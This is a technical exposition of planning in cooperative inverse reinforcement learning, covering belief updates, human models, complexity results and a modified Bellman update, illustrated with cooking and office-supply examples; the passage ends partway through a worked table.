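# Tractable planning under reward uncertainty in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

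## The CIRL game and the assistant's belief

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI system that helps a person without fully knowing what she wants. The model is a game with two players, a human and an AI assistant, who share one reward. That reward depends on a parameter that only the human knows, so the assistant has to infer what she wants from her behaviour while also helping her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is the problem of making an artificial agent pursue what people actually want. Later papers often call the model an assistance game, and many call the assistant "the robot".

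At every step, the assistant has a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the human might want. Planning is the hard part because a good plan must cover every belief that the human's later actions could lead to.

### The game

A CIRL game has these components:

- S, a set of world states;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ;
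- Θ, the set of candidate reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same number for both players;
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior distribution over starting states and reward parameters;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

The game begins by drawing the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human observes θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players observe the current state, choose their actions, and then observe each other's actions. The shared reward accrues at every step, but the assistant's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so the assistant cannot infer θ from the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a variant in which the human moves first within each step and the assistant sees her action before choosing its own.

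A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The quantity that both players want to make large is the expected discounted sum of rewards under their two policies:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The expectation is over the draw of θ and chance events during play. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the human's incentive to teach and the assistant's incentive to learn come from the shared reward alone, because both do better if the assistant understands her.

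A small cooking game illustrates the definitions. It comes from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018). The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato). At each time step, each player adds one unit of any ingredient or waits. Both earn 1 if they make the recipe she wanted and 0 otherwise. She cannot announce the recipe, and this restriction represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want.

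Here the world state is the number of units of each ingredient so far, each player has four actions, and Θ has two members, each with a prior of one half. If the game lasts two steps, the players have four moves in total. Soup needs all four and a sandwich needs three, so when the human wants soup, neither player can waste a move.

### Plans and their values

Suppose for now that the human chooses her actions based only on the recipe she wants and the ingredients already added, not on what the assistant believes or will do. The assistant can then treat her as part of its environment, and its problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent acting over time while part of the state is hidden. In a POMDP, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and after each action the agent receives an observation that gives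 some information about the hidden part. In the cooking game, the hidden part is the recipe and the observations are the human's actions.

Since the assistant will learn more as it goes, it needs a conditional plan rather than a fixed list of actions. Malik and colleagues write such a plan as σ = (a, v), where a is the action to take now and v assigns a further plan to each possible observation. In one of their examples, the assistant first prepares meat. If the human responds with bread, it adds a second slice; if she responds with tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes; if she responds with meat, it adds nothing.

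How good a plan is depends on the hidden state. The α-vector of a plan is the list of values it earns, with one entry for each state the world might really be in:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) · α_σ′(s′, θ)

The sum runs over next states s′ and human actions aᴴ, and σ′ = v(aᴴ) is the plan that σ prescribes after that action. (The reward here depends on the state alone, as in the cooking game.) In words, the value is the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever plan comes next, averaged over the ways in which the world and the human may respond. The human enters through the probability P, which splits into two factors:

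P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

The assistant sees s but not θ. What it can expect from a plan is therefore the average of the entries for the different θ, each weighted by the belief in that θ:

V_σ(b) = Σ b(θ) · α_σ(s, θ)

We illustrate this with made-up numbers in the two-step cooking game, without discounting. In the first step, the human adds a tomato with probability 0.7 if she wants soup and 0.1 if she wants a sandwich; otherwise she adds bread. Adding a tomato when she wants a sandwich is a mistake that spoils the meal. In the second step, she adds her share of the remaining ingredients. For a sandwich this is bread, and for soup it is whichever of tomato and bread she did not add first. The assistant adds meat in the first step, and we compare two ways for it to continue.

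| Assistant's plan | Value if sandwich | Value if soup | Value at belief 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, then a tomato if she added a tomato, or wait if she added bread | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Meat, then a tomato whatever she added | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two middle columns are the α-vectors. The first plan delivers the sandwich unless the human slips, and the soup only if she started with a tomato. The second plan always delivers the soup and never the sandwich. Let b be the probability the assistant assigns to the human wanting soup. The first plan is worth 0.9(1 − b) + 0.7b, or 0.9 − 0.2b, and the second is worth b, so the second is better once b exceeds 0.75. Each plan's value is a straight line in b, and the value of having both plans available is the upper edge of the two lines. The same holds for any finite number of plans, so exact planners can store just the α-vectors that form the upper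 edge instead of a value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

### How the belief changes

In a general POMDP the agent updates its belief by summing over every hidden state it might have come from. In a CIRL game θ never changes, so the only way to have reward parameter θ now is to have had it a moment ago, and the sum shrinks to one term:

b′(θ) ∝ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · b(θ)

The transition probability T does not depend on θ. It multiplies every candidate by the same number and disappears when we rescale the belief to add up to one. The assistant's own action tells it nothing new either, since the assistant chose it without knowing θ. What remains is Bayes' rule with the human's policy as the likelihood:

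b′(θ) = πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ″) · b(θ″)

where the sum runs over all candidates θ″ in Θ.

In the cooking example, with a prior of 0.5 on each recipe, if the human adds a tomato, the likelihood times the prior is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for soup and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for sandwich. The total is 0.40, so the belief in soup rises to 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. If she had added bread instead, it would have fallen to 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. The first result can also be calculated from the odds. A tomato is seven times as likely under soup, so it multiplies the odds on soup by seven, from 1:1 to 7:1. The prior still matters a good deal, since an assistant that began with only 0.1 on soup would reach about 0.44 after the same tomato.

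The update also explains the switch between the two plans at 0.75. If the assistant starts with a belief of 0.75 in soup and then sees bread, its belief falls to exactly 0.5, where adding a tomato and waiting are equally good choices for the last move.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. The assistant can therefore discard the history of play, provided it has updated its belief correctly. The human can also track this belief, because she knows the prior and has seen everything the assistant has seen. This lets her choose an action for its effect on the assistant.

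### The same action under different models of the human

The human's policy supplies the likelihood, so what an observed action tells the assistant depends on that policy. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a person shows an assistant how to cross a park. The assistant knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed, but must infer whether walking on the grass is too. A literal human pursues only her own objective, so she is equally likely to take either route if grass is allowed and keeps to the pavement if it is not. A pedagogic human also wants to inform the assistant, so she walks on the grass whenever that is allowed.

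Suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 that grass is fine and sees her take the pavement. A literal assistant interprets her actions as if she were working alone. She would then take the pavement half the time if grass were fine and every time if it were not, so the assistant's belief drops to one third. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes she is teaching, concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were fine. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, so which one is right depends on the person. The pragmatic assistant infers too much from a literal human, and the literal assistant infers too little from a pedagogic one.

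The cooking game has the same feature. Malik and colleagues describe a human who ignores the assistant and chooses at random among the ingredients her recipe calls for. If she wants soup, she may start with any of the three ingredients, and if she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread or meat. Bread then has probability 1/3 under soup and 1/2 under sandwich, so seeing her choose it lowers the assistant's belief in soup only from 0.5 to 0.4. The human in this model never waits, although in the jointly optimal solutions they compute, waiting can be a deliberate signal.

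A common middle ground between a perfectly rational human and a random one is the Boltzmann-rational human, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, aᴴ; θ))

Q is the value of taking the action and continuing from there, and β sets how strongly she favours the better actions. At β = 0 she acts at random regardless of what she wants, so her behaviour carries no information and the belief never changes. As β grows, she settles on the best action, or chooses evenly among those that tie for best.

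An assistant can learn more by assuming an intermediate β than a very large one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a range of values in a simulated navigation task, where the demonstrator knew how the assistant would interpret her and adapted to it. The assistant lost the least reward at an intermediate β. It learned nothing when β was so low that it expected near-random behaviour. When β was high and it expected near-perfect behaviour, many different values of θ predicted the same path, so the demonstrator had no way to show the assistant which of them was correct.

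### Joint optimum and best response

CIRL involves two planning problems, which papers on the subject do not always distinguish. The first is to find the joint optimum, the pair of policies (πᴴ, πᴿ) with the highest J. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learns θ. The second is to find a best response, the policy that gives the highest J when the other player's policy is fixed. If the human's policy is fixed in advance as a function of state and θ, the assistant's best response solves an ordinary POMDP, which Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call an assistance POMDP in *AssistanceZero*.

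If two policies are jointly optimal, each is a best response to the other, since otherwise one player could raise the shared reward by changing policy. But policies can be best responses to each other without being jointly optimal, as the two-step cooking game shows. Suppose the human always opens with bread, whichever recipe she wants, and the assistant adds meat and then always waits. A human who wants soup cannot get it by opening with a tomato, because soup needs all four moves and the assistant will still wait. The assistant cannot do better by changing its policy, because it cannot infer the recipe from the bread and adding a tomato would be right only half the time. Neither player can improve the result alone, even though they succeed only half the time. They would succeed every time if the human opened with a tomato for soup and bread for a sandwich, and the assistant acted on that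 signal.

So a planner that computes the joint optimum gives the assistant a policy suited to a human who plays her half of it. A real person may not, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players to follow a coordinated policy is infeasible in reality. Computing a best response to a model of the human avoids this difficulty, but the resulting policy is only as good as the designer's model.

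### How CIRL differs from inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a passive observer infers a person's reward function from a record of her behaviour. The method assumes that she pursues her own reward well, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using IRL directly for alignment. The first is that an assistant that adopts the inferred reward as its own may observe a person getting coffee every morning and learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the assistant maximise the human's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. An efficient way to do a task is often a poor way to teach it, and IRL doesn't account for a person who slows down to explain or a learner who asks questions.

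In CIRL terms, IRL is how the assistant updates its belief when it best responds to an expert who demonstrates as if alone. An example about office supplies shows that this expert's policy may not be part of any jointly optimal pair of policies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1.

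An expert acting alone makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, and the assistant's best response is then to make 90 staples. At θ = 0.49, those 90 staples are worth 45.9, while 50 of each item would have been worth 50. The human could have got the assistant to make 50 of each by making one of each herself, which would have reduced the value of her own items by 0.02. In general, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make two staples when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.45, and one of each just above that. By symmetry, she should make two paperclips when θ is above 51/92.

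The example proves that expert demonstration can be suboptimal, though the loss is small. Averaged over all θ, the switch raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.3. The gap was clearer in the paper's navigation experiment, where a simulated human steered a robot for the first half of the time and the robot then acted alone on what it had inferred. Over 500 random reward parameters, demonstrations chosen to inform the robot led to significantly less lost reward than expert ones. Teacher and learner were both programs, so the result is evidence about the incentives in the game rather than about how people teach.

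The office-supply game is also much easier than CIRL in general because the assistant learns nothing more once the human has made her items. From then on, it can act as though θ equalled its average under the belief. This shortcut can fail while the human is still acting, because the assistant may do better to wait for her next move or to leave her room to make an informative one. The planner then has to account for beliefs the assistant may hold later.

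### Four assumptions

Planning methods for CIRL normally take the following for granted, and each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

1. The true θ lies in Θ, and the prior gives it some probability. Bayes' rule only reweights the candidates it starts with, so it can never bring in one that the designer left out.
2. θ stays fixed. The belief update above used this when the sum shrank to one term. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops the assumption for a repeated game in which the human's preference may differ from one round to the next, even at the choice of an adversary who reacts to earlier rounds.
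3. The human knows θ. A researcher who worked on CIRL as an intern at UC Berkeley in 2017 objects, in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, that people do not in reality know their own reward function. The internship project replaced her with a human who is still learning it.
4. The assistant has a correct model of the human, meaning the right πᴴ for the belief update. She need not be rational for this. Malik and colleagues allow her to make mistakes, but the assistant must still know how likely each mistake is. Laidlaw and colleagues regard an accurate human model as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games in complex settings, the other being the cost of planning under uncertainty.

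## How hard the planning problem is

A CIRL game is a special case of a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), a model in which several agents share one reward but observe different things. Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve than POMDPs. CIRL games are easier than most Dec-POMDPs because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. A planner can therefore turn the game into a single-agent POMDP, although one with a very large action space.

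### The general case

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) examines how hard it is to decide whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps. It proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when T is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the size of the problem. A NEXP-complete problem is in NEXP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

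The first half of the proof is short. A policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations an agent might receive, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with T. Writing down a joint policy and computing its value therefore both take exponential time.

For the second half, Bernstein and colleagues translated a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles can cover a huge grid when only certain types may sit next to each other. In the Dec-POMDP, each agent sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it without knowing the other's position. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position or incompatible tiles for neighbouring ones. They can avoid every possible loss only if both policies describe the same valid tiling of the whole grid, so finding a perfect joint policy means solving the puzzle.

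It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for Dec-POMDPs, since NEXP provably contains problems that no such algorithm can solve. Bernstein and colleagues add that any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

For CIRL games, this result is only an upper limit on the difficulty. In the tiling game each agent knows a position that the other does not, whereas in a CIRL game the assistant has no secrets. Restrictions of this kind can make a large difference, but not every restriction helps. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers games in which the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. Adding goal states to such a game leaves it NEXP-complete. If instead each agent's part of the world evolves independently of the other's, and so do its observations, the problem drops to NP-complete. (NP is the class in which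 a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.)

### The coordinator

The reduction to a POMDP comes from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, introduce it with an example in which two controllers each see a shared bit and a private bit, then choose between two actions. A controller's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 16² = 256 pairs of strategies to compare.

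An imagined coordinator sees only the shared bit and gives each controller a prescription, which is a rule for turning the private bit into an action. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair for each value of the shared bit separately, because its choice for one value has no effect on the other. It has to compare only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs. This search still finds the best pair of strategies for the controllers, because every pair corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator and vice versa.

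Nayyar and colleagues extend the idea to games with many steps, where the coordinator's problem becomes a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply it to CIRL.

1. The world state and all past actions are common information, and θ is the human's private information.
2. At each step, the coordinator sees the common information and chooses an action aᴿ for the assistant and a decision rule δ for the human. The decision rule maps each reward parameter in Θ to the action she would take if it were the true one.
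3. The human applies the rule to the true θ and plays δ(θ).
4. The coordinator sees her action and the new world state, and updates its belief.

The update is Bayes' rule with a deterministic human. It keeps the candidates for which the rule prescribes the action she took, drops the others, and rescales:

b′(θ) ∝ 1[δ(θ) = aᴴ] · b(θ)

The coordinator does not have to exist. It uses only information that both players have, so each can work out what it would prescribe.

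The reward parameter θ is the hidden part of this POMDP's state. A full state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| states, as in Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In a general Dec-POMDP, the state would also have to include each agent's private history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. The assistant can also discard the history of play, because an optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator and the assistant have the same belief about θ because they have made the same observations.

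In the two-step cooking game, the coordinator's best first move is to have the assistant choose meat while the human uses the signal described earlier, choosing a tomato for soup or bread for a sandwich.

A brute-force search for this solution would be infeasible. At the first step, the human needs an action for each of the two recipes and the assistant needs one action. At the second step, the assistant needs an action for each of the 16 possible pairs of first actions, and the human needs one for each combination of pair and recipe. That makes 51 choices among four actions, or 4⁵¹ ≈ 5 × 10³⁰ pairs of policies. The coordinator has 4³ = 64 options at the first step. Each leads to at most two different human actions, one per recipe, and after each of these the coordinator again has 64 options. It therefore needs to evaluate at most 64 × 2 × 64 = 8,192 continuations.

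### The price of the reduction

The 64 openings are 16 decision rules times four assistant actions. In general, the human has |Aᴴ| possible actions for each of |Θ| reward parameters, so the coordinator's number of actions is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|

With four actions for each player, this gives 64 for two recipes, 256 for three, 16,384 for six and more than four million for ten. The human still takes only one of four actions, but the coordinator has to specify what she would do under every θ, because what the robot can infer from her action depends on what she would have done under other values of θ. If θ is continuous, as in the office-supply game, a decision rule is a function on an interval, and there are infinitely many such rules.

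Malik and colleagues measured the effect by running exact value iteration on the reduced POMDP. This algorithm works backwards from the last step and builds longer conditional plans out of shorter ones. They tested a game with two ingredients, so each player had three actions including waiting. With two recipes, the coordinator had 27 actions and the program took 4.4 seconds. With three recipes, the coordinator had 81 actions and the running time rose almost ninetyfold, to 395 seconds. With four recipes and 243 actions, the program ran out of its 16 GB of memory. When the game had a third ingredient, the program failed to finish within two hours.

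Most of the decision rules in that search are bad. The planner can avoid listing them by computing the human's response to each of the assistant's plans, as the next section explains, but two other sources of difficulty remain.

### Plans multiply with the horizon

The running time grew so much faster than the number of actions because value iteration builds plans, and the number of possible plans grows far more quickly. Let N_t be the number of conditional plans that last t steps, |A| the number of actions and |Z| the number of possible observations. With one step left, a plan is just an action, so N₁ = |A|. A longer plan consists of an action now and one plan of length t − 1 for each observation. The planner can choose each of these independently, so

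N_t = |A| · (N_{t−1})^|Z|

N_t is |A| raised to the power 1 + |Z| + |Z|² + … + |Z|^(t−1), so it grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. The table applies this formula to the cooking game, where each player has four actions and the observations are the human's four possible actions.

| Steps in the plan | Assistant, with the human's policy fixed | Coordinator, two recipes | Coordinator, six recipes |
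|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 8.5 × 10³⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁸⁸ |

Many of the coordinator's plans are duplicates in practice because they differ only in what happens after a human action that the chosen decision rule never produces. Value iteration also keeps only the plans that are best at some belief, so it never stores all of them. But it has to generate candidates before it can discard them. If only ten plans remain after one step, a coordinator with 64 actions still generates 64 × 10⁴ = 640,000 candidates at the next.

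The first column shows that planning remains hard even when the human's policy is fixed. An assistant with four actions and a known model of the human has more than four trillion three-step plans.

### How many beliefs the planner must cover

The space of beliefs also adds to the computation. A belief over |Θ| candidates has |Θ| − 1 free dimensions, since the probabilities must add up to one. If a planner rounds every probability to a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs for two candidates, 3,003 for six and 92,378 for ten. The planner may need a value for each of these beliefs in every world state.

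The assistant may never reach most of these beliefs, though. Suppose the human follows a deterministic policy that is fixed in advance. Each action the assistant sees then rules out every value of θ for which she would have acted differently, and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Every belief the assistant can reach is therefore the prior restricted to some non-empty subset of Θ, and there are 2^|Θ| − 1 such subsets. With two recipes, the three beliefs are the prior, certainty of soup and certainty of a sandwich. With six recipes, there are at most 63 beliefs. The belief can change at most |Θ| − 1 times during a game, because every change rules out at least one value of θ.

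The same limit applies to the coordinator because its decision rules are also deterministic. So when the human is rational and the prior is known, the coordinator's problem has at most |S| · (2^|Θ| − 1) combinations of world state and belief. If there are few candidates and the number of actions is manageable, a planner could solve the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP with nothing hidden.

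A noisy human removes the limit. If she might take any action under any θ, each observation shifts the odds without eliminating a candidate. In the example from the previous section, a tomato multiplied the odds on soup by 7, and bread divided them by 3. If the human faced that same choice repeatedly, the odds after m tomatoes and n slices of bread would be 7^m / 3^n times the prior odds. No two pairs (m, n) give the same number, so the set of reachable beliefs would keep growing as long as the game lasted. In the worst case, every sequence of human actions leads to a different belief, so four actions and ten steps produce more than a million beliefs.

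Planning with realistic models of people takes more computation. A Boltzmann-rational human has some chance of taking any action, so an assistant that allows for mistakes has to plan for many more beliefs than one that assumes perfect play.

### Worst-case results

The number of plans shows how slow it is to enumerate them, but a cleverer method might not need to. Complexity theory gives limits that apply to every method.

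Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, as Bernstein and colleagues recount. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, with no limit on time. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved this. In the worst case, known exact algorithms take exponential time for finite-horizon POMDPs and doubly exponential time for Dec-POMDPs.

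The result does not automatically apply to the coordinator's POMDP, because it assumes that the problem description lists every action, and here that list is exponentially long. But a planner can search the coordinator's choices depth first, trying one decision rule at a time and storing only the best value so far at each step. This is extremely slow but uses little memory, so CIRL games with a finite horizon of moderate length are also in PSPACE. The saving over general Dec-POMDPs remains even after accounting for the number of decision rules.

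Hardness results for general POMDPs do not automatically apply to CIRL games, because the hidden part of a CIRL game never changes, which could make planning easier. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, show that planning is still hard for an assistant that faces a fixed human policy. They study hidden-goal MDPs, which are assistance POMDPs in which θ is the person's goal and the assistant sees her actions but not the goal. Choosing the assistant's best action over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete even when the world has deterministic dynamics, so the difficulty comes from not knowing the goal rather than from chance events in the world.

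Fern and Tadepalli also looked for easier cases. In a helper-action MDP, the person accepts the assistant's action when it is helpful and can easily ignore it otherwise. Some classes of these problems are still PSPACE-complete, others are NP-complete, and one is solvable in polynomial time. For all of them, a simple myopic policy has regret no larger than the entropy of the prior over goals.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy earns more than a given amount. This matters less for CIRL, for two reasons. First, with a discount factor below 1, a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by ignoring the distant future. At γ = 0.95, for example, all rewards after step 90 are together worth less than 1% of the largest possible total. Second, with finitely many world states and reward parameters, a deterministic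 human leaves only finitely many reachable beliefs, so the problem is a finite MDP that an algorithm can solve exactly. The second argument does not apply to a noisy human.

### One-round games

The problem can be hard even when the horizon is short. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a one-round game played repeatedly. In each round, the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the reward. A human policy maps preferences to actions, and an assistant policy maps human actions to responses. With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A assistant actions, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies, or about a million for six preferences and four actions per player.

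The difficulty is that choosing responses one at a time can miss the best combination, as an invented example shows. A person wants one of six dishes, all equally likely, and can communicate only by ringing a bell once or twice. The assistant then lays out one of three kits. Kit X works for dishes 1 to 3, kit Y for dishes 4 to 6, and kit Z for dishes 2 to 5. Laying out X after one ring and Y after two always succeeds. But an assistant that starts with the most useful single kit will choose Z, and whichever kit it adds for the second signal will cover only one more dish, so it will succeed five times out of six.

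As in the cooking game, the players can get stuck there if the person rings twice for dish 1 and once for everything else, and the assistant answers one ring with Z and two with X. Nayyar and colleagues describe a common procedure that fixes every strategy but one, improves that one, and repeats until no player can improve further alone. They warn that this procedure does not in general find the global optimum, and it may not find it for the kits. In a one-round game, each player's best response is easy to compute, but the joint optimum is not.

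Choosing kits is a version of the maximum coverage problem, a well-known hard problem that asks which k sets from a given collection together contain the most elements. It becomes an assistance game if the elements are the human's possible preferences, the sets are the assistant's actions, and the human has k actions that serve only as signals. The reward is 1 if the assistant's set contains the human's element. A policy for the assistant picks one set per signal, and its success rate with the best human policy is the share of elements that those k sets cover. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage is NP-hard, so the same is true of assistance games. Each round is also a two-step CIRL game in which the human acts first and the assistant second, so even two-step CIRL games have no efficient algorithm that always finds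 the joint optimum, unless P = NP.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can reach the 63%. Their method starts from the fact that the human's best policy is easy to find once the assistant's is fixed: for each θ, she takes the action whose response from the assistant earns the most. Only the assistant's policy remains to be chosen. They write it as a set of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the assistant's response to it, with at most one pair for each human action. (A constraint of this form is called a partition matroid.) The value of a set S of pairs when the preference is θ is the reward of the best pair in it:

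V_θ(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) over the pairs (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S

This function is submodular, which means that the gain from adding a pair never increases as the set grows. In the example, kit X covers three dishes on its own but adds only one when Z is already in use. Submodular functions are hard to maximise exactly but have good approximation algorithms. The paper's algorithm allows fractional choices, such as half of one response and half of another, and replaces V_θ with a concave function that agrees with it on whole choices. Standard methods can maximise a concave function over successive rounds. The algorithm then randomly rounds the fractional result to one response per human action. The 1 − 1/e guarantee accounts for the loss from rounding.

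So far a single planner has controlled both players. When they act separately, the human runs this algorithm and plays her half of its output, while the assistant learns responses from the rewards it receives. The CIRL game does not give the assistant this feedback. The assistant can keep up only if the human rarely changes policy, so she uses a version of the algorithm that switches infrequently. The players' shortfall is measured against 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average per round goes to zero. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, the rate improves to about √T.

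Unless RP = NP, no efficient learner can have a comparable guarantee with a fraction higher than 63%. RP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with errors on one side only, and few computer scientists expect it to equal NP. The proof runs a hypothetical better learner on the coverage game. If k sets can cover everything, then with constant probability the learner will at some point use a pair of policies that succeeds more than 63% of the time by a clear margin. If no k sets can cover much more than 63%, it will never use such a pair. Checking whether the learner uses one would therefore distinguish the two cases, which is an NP-hard problem.

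The positive result also needs the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play starts. If preferences can react to earlier rounds, the players may fall behind the best fixed pair of policies by a constant amount per round forever. The paper proves this with a game in which the assistant has to name which of N preferences the human has, and the human has only N − 1 signals. In hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would have been right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds. But during play, the assistant can name at most one preference with probability above one half in response to each signal. At least one preference therefore has no such signal, and an adversary who knows the players' past behaviour can choose such a preference every round. The players then succeed at most half the time. With ten preferences, they lose at least 0.4 per round relative to the best fixed pair.

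The theorem rules out a general guarantee for an assistant whose behaviour influences what people want. This adversary is an extreme case, though, because people's tastes don't usually change in the way that is worst for their assistants. The paper leaves open what is achievable over long horizons under one fixed preference, which is the usual CIRL setting. The hardness result covers that setting because it already holds for two steps, but the 63% guarantee does not extend to it.

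### When there is more private information

The coordinator's POMDP stays small because the human's only secret is θ. Suppose that she also makes private observations of the world, such as noticing whether the bread is fresh. This is what Emmons and colleagues (2024) call a partially observable assistance game. Her action can now depend on θ and on everything she has privately seen, so the decision rule has to cover every combination. If there are |O| possible private observations at each step, then after t steps there are |Θ| · |O|^t combinations and

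|Aᴴ|^(|Θ| · |O|^t)

decision rules. With two recipes, four actions and one private yes-or-no observation per step, the coordinator has 16 decision rules at the start and more than four billion after three steps. The hidden state grows too, because it has to include her private history. If the assistant has private observations as well, the coordinator needs a decision rule for each player, and the problem is close to the general Dec-POMDP again.

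Sharing information limits this growth. In one special case that Nayyar and colleagues study, the agents share every observation after a fixed delay. Each agent's private history then covers at most the last few steps, so the number of decision rules stops growing. A human who regularly reports what she has seen would have the same effect on the assistant's planning problem, if the assistant understands the reports.

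The problem is milder when several humans each have private information but all share one reward. For example, a group might be planning a meal that everyone can eat, with each person knowing only their own dietary needs. The coordinator chooses a decision rule for each person. With three people who each have two candidates and four actions, there are 16³ = 4,096 combinations of rules, and the belief covers 2³ = 8 possibilities. Both numbers grow exponentially with the size of the group, but they don't grow over time, because nobody learns anything new in private. If the people want different things, the coordinator no longer has a single reward to maximise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the framework so that the assistant maximises the collective utility of people with competing objectives. They compare this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules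 for people who may not want to reveal their preferences.

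## Computing the human's response inside the Bellman update

Malik and colleagues changed only the Bellman update, the step that computes the value of a longer plan from the values of shorter ones. Their change leaves the coordinator's bad decision rules, such as adding a tomato when the human wants a sandwich, out of the search without losing the joint optimum. Value iteration works backwards, so when it considers an action for the assistant, it already has the plans the assistant might follow afterwards. Because the human knows θ, the planner can look up what each of her actions would be worth to her and work out which one she would take.

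### The modified update

Take a plan σ = (aᴿ, v), where v assigns a further plan to each human action. If the true reward parameter is θ and the world is in state s, the value to the human of taking action aᴴ is

Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ; θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

The sum runs over next states s′, and α_v(aᴴ) is the α-vector of the plan the assistant follows after seeing aᴴ. An α-vector has an entry for each θ, and the human knows which entry applies to her, so the assistant's belief doesn't appear in the formula.

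A rational human takes the action with the highest value. The ordinary update averages over her actions using a policy fixed in advance, and the modified update takes a maximum instead:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ; θ) over the human's actions aᴴ

The two-step cooking game shows the difference. Suppose the assistant adds meat in the first step. In the second, it adds a tomato if the human opened with a tomato, and otherwise waits. The table gives the value of each opening move by the human, assuming she plays the second step well.

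| Human's first action | Assistant's second action | Value if sandwich | Value if soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Tomato | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 |

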